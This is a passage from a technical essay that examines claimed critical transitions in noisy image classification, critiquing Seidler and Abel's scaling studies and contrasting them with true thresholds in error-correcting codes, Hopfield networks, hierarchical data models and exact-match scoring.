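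The overlap is only moderately strong evidence, because the noise levels were far apart. The study took a reading every 300 steps of a 3,000-step noise schedule. κ, calculated from that schedule, is about 0.6, 1.6, 3.9, 12, 46 and 242 at the first six readings and above 1,000 at the other four. A sudden drop between 12 and 46 would look almost the same on this plot as a gradual decline across the whole interval. An R² above 0.99 adds little, because most of the readings lie on the flat parts of the curve. The overlap plot also shows the best of the ten runs at each setting, not their average. Seidler and Abel recorded the spread between runs, but they did not test whether it grows with network size near the transition.

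There is a simple reason to expect the curves to overlap. Imagine a classifier that knows two unrelated clean pictures exactly and only has to decide which of them lies under the noise. This is the flat-boundary problem again, with a margin of half the distance between the pictures. If the pictures have d pixels of unit variance, its accuracy is about

Φ(√(d/2)/κ).

For EMNIST's 784 pixels, this gives 95% at κ = 12, 67% at κ = 46 and 53% at κ = 242. Real characters are harder to classify, since they resemble one another, vary within each class and come in 47 classes. Extra hidden units cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed, so networks of every size should fail gradually and by roughly the same noise level. The 2024 study includes part of this argument, that a large network can't compensate once the information is lost.

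### Photographs with noise added at test time

In 2025 Seidler and Abel tested EfficientNet, a family of image networks whose standard versions range from B0, with 5.3 million parameters, to B7, with 66 million. They used networks already trained on ImageNet and added noise only to the test images. On a 5,000-step noise schedule, accuracy fell sharply towards zero between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Larger networks were more accurate, and their accuracy fell more sharply. Seidler and Abel report one critical value for all eight networks, step 1845.934.

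The eight networks differ in size by a factor of only 12. Seidler and Abel call this inadequate for a scaling study, which in their view needs a range of at least a thousandfold, and they add that the scaling was not very pronounced among these networks. They therefore trained smaller EfficientNets from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. These networks started at about 10,000 parameters and spanned a thousandfold range. For each one, they found the noise levels at which accuracy crossed an upper and a lower value, such as 0.8 and 0.2, and took the distance between them as the transition width. With both axes logarithmic, width against parameter count N followed a straight line:

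width ∝ N^(−0.27).

The transition keeps 54% of its width with ten times as many parameters, 29% with a hundred times as many, and 15% with a thousand times as many. Halving the width takes 13 times as many parameters. The exponent in Cover's puzzle is 1/2, so the transition there keeps 32% of its width when the puzzle is ten times larger. A transition with a smaller exponent would be just as real, because a width that follows any negative power of size shrinks toward zero as size grows. The exponent also depends on the measure of size. Parameter counts grow roughly as the square of the number of units per layer, so the same data would give an exponent of about 0.54 if size meant units per layer.

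The transition width keeps shrinking as network size increases a thousandfold. This is the most direct kind of evidence for a critical transition, and the best so far in noisy image classification. How strongly it supports the claim depends on the noise scale, the definition of width, and whether the drop in accuracy stays at the same noise level in larger networks.

### The noise scale

The horizontal axis in the 2025 study is the step number of the noise schedule. Seidler and Abel don't give κ for these steps, so the values below are a new calculation from their settings. At step t the schedule adds noise with variance

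β = 0.0001 + 0.000004t,

and the share of the picture's variance that survives, written ᾱ, is the product of (1 − β) over all the steps so far. The noise scheme goes back to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). In its standard form, which *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) writes out, the picture's weight μ is √ᾱ and the noise's weight σ is √(1 − ᾱ), so that κ = √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ).

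| Step | Share of the original's amplitude left, √ᾱ | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.7 |
| 1,500 | 0.097 | 10 |
| 1,846 | 0.030 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 61 |
| 2,500 | 0.0017 | 600 |

The equations in the 2025 paper lack the square roots. This is probably a misprint, since the 2024 paper includes them, and the square-root formula reproduces the κ values on that paper's example images to within 1%. If the 2025 code did omit the roots from the mixing formula, κ would rise from about 7 at step 1,000 to about 3,700 at step 2,000, and accuracy would fall over an even wider range of noise.

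With the square roots, relative noise rises 23-fold between steps 1,000 and 2,000, where the "sharp" bend appears. A smooth decline easily fits within that range, since even the two-class flat-boundary curve needs only a thirteenfold rise. The bend looks sharp partly because the schedule doubles the relative noise about every 300 steps near step 1,000 but every 170 steps near step 2,000.

The paper also gives the logarithm of the noise level σ at the critical step as about 11. In this scheme σ never exceeds 1, so its logarithm cannot be positive. The base-2 logarithm of 2,000 is 10.97, so the figure is almost certainly the logarithm of the step number.

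### The common critical step

Curves that cross at the same noise level for every network size would support a critical transition, but this crossing is hard to interpret. The text says that accuracy bends towards near zero between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and it gives the critical step as both 1845.934 and roughly 2,000. If all eight networks are already close to chance there, their curves have to meet, whether accuracy fell suddenly or gradually. In Cover's puzzle, by contrast, the curves cross at a probability of 1/2, while they are still falling steeply. Reporting each network's accuracy at the critical step would help settle this, as would an error margin for the step itself. Three decimal places are far too precise, because the schedule defines only whole steps.

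Seidler and Abel's explanation for the failure is also doubtful. They write that the signal-to-noise ratio is so small at this point that no information remains. But a classifier that only had to tell apart two known images of 384 by 384 pixels, the size in the experiment, would still be almost perfect at κ = 33, because √(d/2)/κ is about 8. The noise therefore hasn't erased the picture, and the limit probably lies at least partly in the networks and their training. A practical network might still fail at this noise level, because recognising an unfamiliar dog is much harder than matching a known picture.

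Training can change that limit. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, making as little as 5% of the training images noisy substantially raised accuracy on fully noisy test images. The networks B0 to B7 were trained in similar ways on clean photographs, so a shared failure point near step 1,846 could be a result of that training, and a different training recipe might move it.

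### Other reasons for the narrowing

The 2025 paper defines the transition width in two incompatible ways. One formula takes the difference in β between the points where accuracy crosses the two levels. Since β rises linearly with the step number, this amounts to counting steps. A later passage defines the width as the difference between the two accuracy levels themselves. The experimenter chooses those levels, so this difference cannot depend on the network. The plotted widths presumably follow the first definition.

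It is also unclear which accuracy levels Seidler and Abel used for the smallest networks. They give pairs such as (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8), but they also report that these networks were very inaccurate, and a network whose best accuracy is 0.3 never reaches 0.8 or 0.9. They may have rescaled each curve by its best accuracy, as they did in 2024, or used lower levels for these networks. The choice matters because fixed levels make better networks seem to have sharper transitions.

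An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that every network's accuracy follows exactly the same smooth curve,

accuracy = A / (1 + κ/κ½),

where A is its best accuracy and κ½ is the noise ratio that halves it. (The formula ignores the small chance level.) Now compare a weak network with a strong one that has a higher best accuracy and tolerates ten times as much noise.

| | Weak network | Strong network |
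|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy A | 50% | 90% |
| κ½ | 4 | 40 |
| κ where accuracy is 40% | 1 | 50 |
| κ where accuracy is 10% | 16 | 320 |
| Rise in κ between these points | 16-fold | 6.4-fold |
| Same distance in 2025 schedule steps | about 1,080 | about 420 |

The measured width shrinks by 61%, although the two curves have the same shape on a logarithmic κ axis. Two effects contribute. The levels of 40% and 10% span most of the weak network's fall but only the lower part of the strong network's fall. The strong network's fall also lies further along the schedule, where each step multiplies the noise by more.

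Rescaling each curve by its best accuracy removes the first effect but not the second. The strong network would still fall from 80% to 20% of its best accuracy over about 730 steps, a third fewer than the weak one. So a shrinking width in steps is evidence of a critical transition only if the fall stays around a fixed noise level. The study reports a common critical step for B0 to B7, but none for the smaller CIFAR-100 networks from which it estimates the exponent.

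With these numbers, the two effects reproduce only part of the published result. An exponent of 0.27 over a thousandfold range requires the width to shrink to 15% of its initial value, but in the example it shrinks only to 39%. With fixed levels, the effect would be larger for networks that barely reach the upper level. If the weak network's best accuracy were 41%, its fall from 40% to 10% would span a 124-fold range of κ. The narrowing might be partly real, but the published exponent isn't a reliable measure of it until the two effects are removed.

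Other evidence fits the rival explanation that larger networks look sharper because they are better networks. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of the same vision transformer with the same number of parameters, patch size and image resolution but different training recipes. The better recipe raised accuracy from 81.8% to 85.1% on clean images and from 60.9% to 74.5% on noisy ones. They also found that patch size and resolution had much more effect than model size on how a network's ranking changed under noise. Raising the resolution of their smallest transformer from 224 to 384 pixels on a side improved its clean accuracy by about 3 points but reduced its noisy accuracy by about 10. A scaling study therefore has to keep everything except size fixed, which is difficult because larger networks tend to be better trained too.

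Seidler and Abel point out that different pairs of levels gave the same slope, with similar scatter around the line, so the result doesn't come from one odd choice of levels. But the pairs don't confirm the result independently, because they all come from the same accuracy curves, and networks that happen to be unusually good or bad will deviate in the same direction for each pair. Seidler and Abel round the exponent to 0.3 and give no error margin.

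The larger networks are a reason for caution too. If the exponent of 0.27 applied to them, B7's transition would be about half as wide as B0's, which should be easy to see. Yet the paper describes the scaling among these networks as not very pronounced. The two sets of networks had different training data and test images, so a single line shouldn't be fitted to both. Still, if the transition is a crossover, we would expect the narrowing to weaken among larger networks. The paper is also unclear about which images the eight networks classified. One passage names Imagenette, a subset of ten easily recognised classes, and another names the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images. The fall in accuracy could differ considerably between the two, because an easy class can remain recognisable under much more noise than a difficult one.

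### The disagreement between the two studies

The 2025 curves narrow as the networks get larger, but the 2024 curves don't. The range of sizes doesn't explain the difference, because the 2024 networks varied widely. With 784 inputs and 47 outputs, going from 2 to 128 hidden units raises the parameter count from about 1,700 to 107,000. If the exponent of 0.27 applied to these networks, the largest would have a transition only a third as wide as the smallest. The rescaled curves would then not have overlapped so well, unless all the transitions were too narrow for the widely spaced readings to resolve.

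The mechanism may really have differed between the 2024 and 2025 experiments. In 2024 each network was trained on the kind of noise used in its test, which Tahmassebpur and colleagues found to be the best preparation, and the small images themselves limited accuracy. Under those conditions, network size has little influence on where or how the accuracy curves fall. In 2025 the networks were trained only on clean images and failed while the pictures still held usable information, so size could have more effect. If a bias towards one wrong answer grew with network size relative to the random scatter, it would also narrow the transition.

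But the studies also measured their curves differently. In 2024 Seidler and Abel rescaled accuracy by each network's own best score and used a logarithmic κ axis. In 2025 they used the step number as the axis and may have used fixed accuracy levels. Plotted as in 2024, the curves of the two invented networks would have the same shape and width, with the strong network's curve shifted to the right, but with step numbers and fixed accuracy levels the strong network's transition would look much narrower. Measurement alone could therefore explain why only the 2025 curves seemed to narrow, though not why the 2024 curves also fell at the same noise level. We can't tell from the published results whether the narrowing comes from the measurement or from a difference in mechanism, but replotting the curves would be an easy check.

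### The case for the approach, and its limits

The practical argument for this research is that it could save money. A company that builds cameras for self-driving cars may want to know how large a network it needs to cope with sand or water on the lens. If width and accuracy follow a power law, the company could measure it on small, cheap networks and extrapolate. Seidler and Abel stress that even networks too inaccurate to be useful can contribute to the measurement. They also hope to find universality classes, which in physics are groups of different systems with the same critical exponents. An exponent measured once would then apply to a whole class of networks.

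The extrapolation doesn't require a critical transition, since a smooth power law that held over the relevant sizes would work just as well. Universality does require one, but the evidence for universality is thin because it comes from a single architecture family. Seidler and Abel write that limited computing power kept them from testing a wide enough variety of models, that they can't yet tell which other models would behave the same way, and that these are first results. They also assumed that the transition exists when they measured scaling, so their fit estimates an exponent but doesn't test whether the width follows a power law or levels off. Their broader statement that the principles of statistical mechanics hold for deep learning goes well beyond this evidence.

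The paper Seidler and Abel posted in June 2025 appears to have drawn no published replication or reply. The closest related work, *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026), studies a different kind of damage, the removal of parts of the network. It measures loss, a continuous score, for training sets of different sizes, tries to collapse the curves onto one another, and reports error margins for the fitted constants. It also compares two scaling laws, an ordinary power law and a form from two-dimensional magnets in which the transition narrows more slowly than any power of size. Its power-law fits include exponents of 1/8.1 and 1/11, so small that with ten times as much data the transition would keep 75% to 81% of its width. Over a limited range of sizes, such slow narrowing is hard to distinguish from a width that is levelling off.

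Seidler and Abel could do much of the missing test for input noise without new training. They could rescale each of their existing CIFAR-100 curves between chance and its best accuracy, then plot the curves against the logarithm of κ. If the midpoints settled at a fixed noise level and the widths still shrank as a power of size, the case for a critical transition would be much stronger. If the curves only moved to the right, the exponent of 0.27 would mostly describe the noise schedule.

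## When noise does produce a true threshold

Noise can produce a critical transition in a system that corrects errors in repeated stages, each working on the output of the one before. Suppose a stage removes most errors when it receives few but creates new ones when it receives many. Then at some critical error rate, the stage leaves the number of errors unchanged. Errors dwindle from stage to stage below this rate and multiply above it. After many stages, a tiny difference in the starting error rate determines whether the system is almost always right or no better than guessing. The formula Φ(m/σ) has no such feedback because it describes a single decision.

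### Error-correcting codes

Engineers use this mechanism deliberately. An error-correcting code adds redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. As a simplified example, take a code with blocks of seven symbols, in which the decoder repairs any single error but fails if there are two or more. Each block then serves as one symbol in a larger block of seven, and so on. If a share q of the symbols at one level are wrong, independently of one another, the share at the next level is

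q′ = 1 − (1 − q)^7 − 7q(1 − q)^6.

For small q this is about 21q², so rare errors become much rarer. The critical value is q ≈ 0.058. If 5% of the symbols are wrong at the start, the error rates at the next five levels are 4.4%, 3.6%, 2.4%, 1.1% and 0.24%. If 7% are wrong, they are 8%, 11%, 16%, 32% and 71%. Each extra level makes the change around 5.8% steeper but leaves the critical value the same.

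### Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network is a memory made of N units, each with the value +1 or −1. It stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between units. Each unit repeatedly takes the sign of a weighted sum of all the others. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, these updates should restore the original. But the stored patterns interfere with one another, and this interference acts like noise on every sum. The strength of the noise depends on the load α, the number of stored patterns divided by N.

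Mehlig (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, compares the errors after one update with the errors after many. If the network starts from a perfect copy of a stored pattern, the share of units still correct after one update is Φ(1/√α). This is the smooth flat-boundary curve again, with √α as the noise. The error rate rises smoothly from about 0.4% at α = 0.138 to 1.3% at α = 0.2.

With repeated updates, the wrong units distort the sums of all the other units, which can cause more errors. At low loads, the network still settles close to the stored pattern. Solving Mehlig's equations for the final state gives an error rate of about 1.6% just below a load of α = 0.138. Just above it, the rate is 50%, which is chance for units with two values. A network of 1,000 units can therefore store 137 patterns reliably, but adding one or two more reduces its recall to chance.

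The jump is exact only in a network with infinitely many units, and the change is less abrupt in small networks. Estimates of where the jump occurs also vary slightly by method. A simple averaging theory gives 0.1379, a more exact one gives 0.1382, and simulations extrapolated to infinite size give 0.143 ± 0.002.

Random errors in the updates lower the critical load. With very few stored patterns, the network can tolerate noise up to a critical strength, which we can set to 1. The average agreement m between the network and the stored pattern then satisfies

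m = tanh(m / noise strength),

where m = 1 means a perfect match and m = 0 means chance. About 98% of the units are right at a noise strength of 0.5, 75% at 0.91 and 50% at 1 or above. The agreement falls continuously to zero, but its slope becomes infinite at the critical strength. So the same network has a discontinuous transition when it stores too many patterns and a continuous one when its updates are too noisy.

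This is the kind of collective failure that the magnet analogy requires, because the units influence one another. However, the noise in a Hopfield network disturbs every update, while test-time noise disturbs a classifier's input once. An ordinary image classifier also stops after a fixed number of layers, so the Hopfield result doesn't apply to it directly.

### A hierarchy that corrects its own errors

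The redundancy that makes repeated correction possible can also come from the data. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) studied artificial data from the Random Hierarchy Model. This data has nested parts, much as a picture of a leopard contains a head and paws, the head contains eyes and ears, and the eyes contain edges.

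The model generates each item from the top down. It first picks one of v classes, then picks at random one of the m rules for that class. Each rule replaces the class with a string of s features drawn from an alphabet of v symbols. The model then expands each feature in the same way. After L levels there are s^L visible symbols, the leaves of the tree. The rules are random but fixed, and no two features can produce the same string, so without noise the leaves determine the class exactly.

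The redundancy comes from the strings that no rule produces. There are v^s possible strings at each step, and the v features produce only mv of them, a share of

f = m / v^(s−1).

For example, when s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs are valid, so f = 1/4. A damaged pair is therefore usually invalid, which makes the error detectable.

Sclocchi and colleagues use a number ε between 0 and 1 to describe how uncertain noise makes the leaves. Each leaf's true symbol has probability 1 − ε + ε/v, and every other symbol has ε/v. Belief propagation, an algorithm that is exact on trees, infers the class from these probabilities. For each group of s leaves, it multiplies the probabilities of the symbols in each valid string, adds the results for all strings that belong to the same parent feature, and rescales the totals to sum to 1, which gives a probability for each possible parent.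 The algorithm then treats the parents as the new leaves and repeats the calculation, level by level, up to the class at the top.

Let p be the probability of the true symbol at one level. Averaged over the random choice of rules, the probability at the next level is

p′ = F(p) = [p^s + f (m−1)/(mv−1) (1 − p^s)] / [p^s + f (1 − p^s)].

The term p^s is the weight of the true string, since all s symbols have to be right. The term f(1 − p^s) is the weight of the wrong strings that are valid; the impossible ones are excluded. A small share of the valid wrong strings, (m−1)/(mv−1), also belong to the true parent, so the numerator counts them as successes.

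### When correction can work

Whether the class can survive any noise depends on the product sf. If each symbol is wrong with a small probability δ, a group of s symbols contains an error with probability about sδ. The error escapes detection only if the damaged string is valid, which happens with probability f, so the error rate at the next level is about sfδ.

If sf is below 1, small error rates shrink from level to level. In the example sf = 0.5, so they halve. The map F then has three fixed points, where p′ = p. Those at p = 1 (certainty) and p = 1/v (guessing) attract nearby values. The threshold is the unstable fixed point between them, which repels values in both directions.

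If sf is above 1, the unstable point in the middle disappears and p = 1 becomes unstable. Any noise then grows on the way up the tree, and the class is lost if the tree is deep enough. With m = 24 instead of 8, three quarters of all pairs are valid and sf = 1.5. If the true symbols start with a probability of 0.99, that probability falls to 0.59 after ten levels and 0.12 after thirteen. Too few strings are impossible for the errors to be detected, so there is no phase in which the class can be recovered.

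For s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, the unstable solution of p = F(p) is p ≈ 0.293, which corresponds to a critical noise level of ε ≈ 0.73. The class is therefore still recoverable in a deep tree when the true symbol has a probability of only 30% at every leaf, because the remaining 70% is divided among 31 other symbols. The next table shows how p changes from two starting values, one on each side of the threshold.

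| Level | Start at p = 0.35 (ε = 0.67) | Start at p = 0.25 (ε = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.541 | 0.138 |
| 6 | 0.735 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.901 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.031 |

The first start passes 0.9 in eight steps, while the second sinks to the chance level of 1/32 ≈ 0.031.

The slope of F at the unstable point is about 1.44, so each level multiplies a small distance from the threshold by about that factor. The range of noise over which the class is lost shrinks by the same factor with each added level. Iterating the formula gives the widths below, measured between 90% and 10% of the way from chance to certainty.

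| Levels | Leaves | Fall begins at ε | Fall ends at ε | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.702 | 0.735 | 0.034 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.7291 | 0.7300 | 0.0009 |

This meets the criteria for a critical transition. The width of the fall in accuracy shrinks as a power of the number of leaves, with an exponent of about −0.53, and the position of the fall converges to a fixed noise level well inside the scale. Relabelling the noise axis cannot remove the transition.

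The formula ignores differences between individual nodes of the tree, but this matters little. Sclocchi and colleagues ran exact belief propagation on ten-level trees with specific random rules, and the results followed the averaged theory closely. A follow-up paper, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024), located the transition at ε ≈ 0.74 in simulated nine-level trees.

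Only the class, at the top of the tree, has a sharp transition. The probability of recovering a leaf or a low-level feature changes smoothly over the whole range of noise. Above the threshold, many small features can still be recovered although the class cannot. In a noisy picture of a leopard, for example, the ears and paws might still be recognisable when the leopard is not.

### Tests on photographs

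To look for the same pattern in real images, Sclocchi and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without class labels. They added noise to a photograph up to a chosen step of a 1,000-step schedule, then had the model remove it. With little noise, the model reproduced the same subject with slightly different details. With more noise, it produced a different subject, often with parts of the original. In one case, a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights.

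They measured the change by feeding the original and the regenerated image to a trained classifier, ConvNeXt, and comparing the activity in each of its layers. The similarity of the final class scores dropped sharply about halfway through the schedule, while similarity in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, declined smoothly. After the drop, the order of similarity across layers reversed, and the early layers became the most similar. Three versions of another network, ResNet, gave the same result.

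The reversal is better evidence for a hierarchy than the drop is. Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the procedure with two simple clouds of points in 1,024 dimensions, which have no parts or sub-parts. Class similarity still dropped, at about 60% of the schedule, but the network's inner layers changed together with the class scores, and the curves never crossed.

It is harder to tell whether the drop in real images is a critical transition, partly because each point on the curves shows the most common similarity among 10,000 images, not the average. If some images keep their class and others change it, the similarities may form two groups. The most common value then jumps when the group that changed class becomes larger, even if images move between the groups gradually.

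The horizontal axis is again a step number. On the original linear schedule for 1,000-step diffusion models, the noise-to-signal ratio κ rises from about 2.0 at step 400 to 6.1 at step 600. If the image model used this schedule, a drop between those steps would cover a threefold range of noise. Under the smooth formula for a thousand classes, the drop spans only a 2.4-fold range, so repeated correction isn't needed to explain a drop over a threefold range. The direct test would be to repeat the experiment on photographs with twice as many levels of structure, but that isn't possible.

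### Correlated changes in text and images

In the follow-up study, Sclocchi and colleagues looked for a different sign of a critical point. When noise changes a high-level feature in the tree, all the leaves below it tend to change together. Closer to the threshold, changes reach higher-level features, so larger blocks of leaves change together. The researchers show that, in the model, the correlation length of these changes grows without limit as ε approaches its critical value and shrinks again on the other side.

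The susceptibility, roughly the number of symbols that change together, peaked at the critical noise level in the simulated trees. It also peaked when the idealised noise was replaced with masking, which hides a random share of the leaves completely. The threshold was then at about 30% masked. Masking is so damaging because a pair with one hidden symbol could be any of about eight valid strings on average, which may belong to eight different parents.

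Not all correlated data behave this way. Sclocchi and colleagues also analysed random fields in which nearby points are correlated but there is no hidden tree. The correlation length of the changes kept increasing up to the highest noise level, rather than peaking at an intermediate one.

Real text did have a peak. The researchers took 300 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), masked part of each, and had a diffusion language model fill the gaps, with 50 random maskings at each masking level. When few tokens were masked, only isolated words changed. At about 60% masked, whole clusters changed together, with a correlation length of seven to eight tokens, and at higher levels the clusters shrank again. For images, they divided each picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and tracked how much each patch's content changed. The susceptibility peaked at 60% to 70% of the noise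 schedule, where the image's class also changed.

Sclocchi and colleagues conclude that the peak establishes a phase transition in language, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) likewise describes the transition as confirmed in both images and text. The peaks support a hidden hierarchy, since the comparison data without one had no peak. They're weaker evidence for a critical transition, which would require the peak to keep growing in larger systems. The text experiment used passages of one length and summed correlations only up to a distance of ten tokens, which limits how high the peak can be. A correlation length of seven or eight tokens is also short compared with a 128-token passage. In the images, changes were correlated across the whole grid, but the grid was only seven patches wide, which makes it hard to distinguish a diverging correlation length from one that is merely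 long.

### From regenerated images to classifier accuracy

These experiments track the class of a regenerated image, which differs from a classifier's accuracy on the noisy image. A diffusion model samples from the images that could lie under the noise, in proportion to their probability, while a good classifier picks the most probable class. Suppose that, given the noisy image, one class has a probability of 40% and the other 60% is spread evenly over 999 classes. The classifier is right 40% of the time. The regenerated image has the original class only about 16% of the time, because both images must belong to the favoured class (0.4 × 0.4). The class of regenerated images can therefore change well before a classifier fails.

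At a true threshold the two measures agree. In an infinitely deep tree with too many masked leaves, the chance of regenerating the original class falls to 1/v. This can happen only if all v classes have become equally probable, in which case no classifier can do better than guessing. The idealised noise is a poorer guide to accuracy because it slightly favours the true symbol at every leaf, so the averaged formula gives the true class a tiny lead even above the threshold.

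The jump is exact only with infinitely many levels, and real images have a limited number. With five levels in the example above, the fall still takes up more than a fifth of the noise scale and would look like a smooth decline on a plot.

The Random Hierarchy Model also differs from the experiments of Seidler and Abel in that its transition narrows as the *data* become deeper. The critical noise level depends on s, v and m, which also describe the data. Making the classifier larger changes none of these properties. The model could therefore explain why many good networks fail at a similar noise level, but it doesn't predict that the transition keeps narrowing as a network gains parameters. At most, a larger network might carry out more of the available correction steps, and its curve would narrow only until it used every level in the data. This would appear as a crossover on a plot of width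 against network size.

It is also uncertain how closely ordinary classifiers approximate belief propagation. Sclocchi and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on 300,000 examples from a seven-level version of the model. The network reached 99.2% accuracy on clean data, and its layers gave the same crossing curves as ConvNeXt. But it received only clean items, either original or regenerated, and the exact algorithm removed the noise. Training on clean pictures doesn't require a classifier to combine uncertain evidence, so it may fail at much lower noise levels than the optimal method would.

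### Depth without redundancy

Many layers don't guarantee error correction, because the same operation can remove errors or amplify them depending on whether its inputs are redundant. The simplest example is a majority vote among three bits. If the bits are copies of one original and each is wrong with a small probability q, the vote is wrong with probability about 3q², so voting removes errors. If the bits are independent and random, flipping one changes the result whenever the other two disagree, which happens half the time. A flip rate of q then becomes about 1.5q, so voting amplifies errors.

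Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, proved what happens in untrained networks with random weights. The inputs are strings of n bits with values of +1 and −1. Every layer has n units, and each unit outputs the sign of a randomly weighted sum of the layer below. If two inputs differ in a share u of their bits, each unit in the next layer differs with probability

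g(u) = (2/π) arctan √(u/(1 − u)).

A difference of 1% becomes 6.4% after one layer, then 16%, 26%, 34% and 40%, approaching 50%, where the two signals are unrelated. The slope of g at zero is infinite, so the layers always amplify small differences and never correct them. Small differences also grow in the Random Hierarchy Model when sf exceeds 1.

A family of networks is *noise sensitive* if, when any fixed share of the input bits is flipped, however small, the correlation between the new output and the original approaches zero as n grows. It is *noise stable* if flipping a small enough share of the bits, the same for every n, keeps the probability that the output changes as low as desired. Jonasson and colleagues show that these random networks are noise sensitive if the number of layers grows without limit as n does, however slowly. If the number of layers stays bounded, they are noise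 stable, provided that the final step from the last layer to the answer is stable too.

Structure in the weights can change the result. Deep networks become noise stable again if the correlation between the weights leading to different units of a layer approaches 1 fast enough as n grows, but they remain noise sensitive if it approaches 1 slowly enough. Jonasson and colleagues also analysed a simple convolutional network whose units each take a majority vote over a small window of the layer below. This network is noise stable if neighbouring windows are shifted by one position, and noise sensitive if they are shifted by two or more.

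In the noise-sensitive networks, the output loses its connection to the input at any noise level above zero once the network is large enough. The critical noise level is therefore zero, with no plateau of good performance before a collapse. Jonasson and colleagues stress that their setting is far from practice, because their networks are untrained and real ones use other activation functions. Training on redundant data could make networks correct noise instead of amplifying it, and deep classifiers' tolerance of moderate noise suggests that it does so to some extent.

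### Noise that removes a transition

Noise during training can also smooth out a jump that would otherwise occur. Schottky and Krey (1997), in *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons*, calculated how a small two-layer "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network of the same design. They varied the number of training examples per adjustable weight, added noise during training, and then measured without noise how often the student and teacher agreed on new inputs.

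Without noise, some designs have an "Aha" transition, in which the student only guesses until it has a critical number of examples and then begins to generalise. With input noise, the transition remains but requires more examples. For a network with two hidden units that computes whether their outputs match, noise as strong as the signal reaching each hidden unit quadruples the critical number.

One design with four hidden units behaves differently. It gives a positive answer if exactly one or all four of the units are active. It generalises to some extent from the start, then jumps to a higher level of accuracy at a critical number of examples. Input noise during training removes this jump, so accuracy improves smoothly, but randomly flipped labels leave it in place. Schottky and Krey found this only in this design and left open whether input noise would also remove similar jumps in other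 networks.

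## How scoring, averaging and sampling create or hide a sudden drop

The way researchers score answers, which results they average, and where and how often they measure can make accuracy seem to drop suddenly when a network's answers get worse gradually. These choices can also produce a smooth accuracy curve when the network fails abruptly on each image.

### Scores that need every part right

Suppose a network reads 20-digit serial numbers from noisy photographs, and it gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others. An all-or-nothing score, such as exact match, gives credit only if every digit is right. For L digits the expected score is

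score = q^L.

At q = 0.99 the network reads 82% of the serial numbers correctly, and at q = 0.90 it reads 12%. The score falls by 70 points when digit accuracy falls by 9 points, because a small relative loss in q causes a relative loss in q^L about L times as large.

This also narrows the fall. The next table uses strings of two-valued symbols, each correct with probability Φ(m/σ), the flat-boundary formula for a margin m. As before, the fall starts when the score is 90% of the way from chance to perfect and ends when it is 10% of the way.

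| Symbols in the string | Fall begins at σ | Fall ends at σ | Range of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61m | 8.0m | 13-fold |
| 5 | 0.49m | 2.4m | 4.9-fold |
| 20 | 0.39m | 0.81m | 2.1-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.27m | 0.35m | 1.3-fold |

The classifier is the same in every row, and string length is a property of the test, not the network. At σ = 0.81m the classifier gets 89% of the symbols right, but only 10% of the 20-symbol strings. As the strings get longer, the fall keeps narrowing but also moves towards zero noise, so it doesn't converge on any positive noise level.

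Ordinary accuracy produces a milder form of the same effect because it measures only whether the right class scores highest. This contributes to the late collapse that Tahmassebpur and colleagues found with noisy training images. The useful signal shrinks steadily with 1 − p, but accuracy barely changes until random variation is large enough to put a wrong class ahead.

### Errors that cluster

The formula q^L assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't. One photograph may be much noisier than the next, so that many of its digits are misread together. The share of serial numbers read entirely correctly can therefore vary widely, even when digit accuracy stays at 90%.

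| How the errors fall in 20-digit strings | Digits right | Strings right |
|---|---|---|
| Every string has exactly two wrong digits | 90% | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 90% | 12% |
| A fifth of the strings have half their digits wrong, and the rest are perfect | 90% | 80% |
| A tenth of the strings have every digit wrong, and the rest are perfect | 90% | 90% |

When errors cluster completely, the string score equals the digit score and falls just as gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, apply q^L to language models and acknowledge that errors there are only approximately independent.

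Hearing researchers were using the formula, with a correction for clustering, long before that. Boothroyd and Nittrouer (1988), in *Mathematical treatment of context effects in phoneme and word recognition*, played syllables in noise to 32 young adults with normal hearing. Each syllable had three phonemes (units of sound): a consonant, a vowel and a consonant. The researchers related the two scores by

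whole = part^j,

where j is the effective number of independent parts. If j equals the actual number of parts, recognising one part doesn't help with the others. If j = 1, a listener who recognises any part recognises the whole. For nonsense syllables, the simple cube of the phoneme score comes close to the measured syllable score at every noise level.

| Speech level relative to noise | Phonemes right | Whole syllables right | Cube of phoneme score |
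|---|---|---|---|
| −6 dB | 43.7% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| −3 dB | 59.1% | 18.7% | 20.6% |
| 0 dB | 68.7% | 30.9% | 32.4% |
| +3 dB | 85.1% | 62.9% | 61.6% |

The fitted exponent was 3.07 for nonsense syllables and 2.46 for real words, where a listener who catches two sounds can often work out the third. A second experiment tested 40 listeners on four-word sequences. For random sequences such as "girls white car blink", the exponent was 4.13 ± 0.32, which is consistent with listeners recognizing each word independently. For meaningful sentences such as "most birds can fly", it averaged 2.21.

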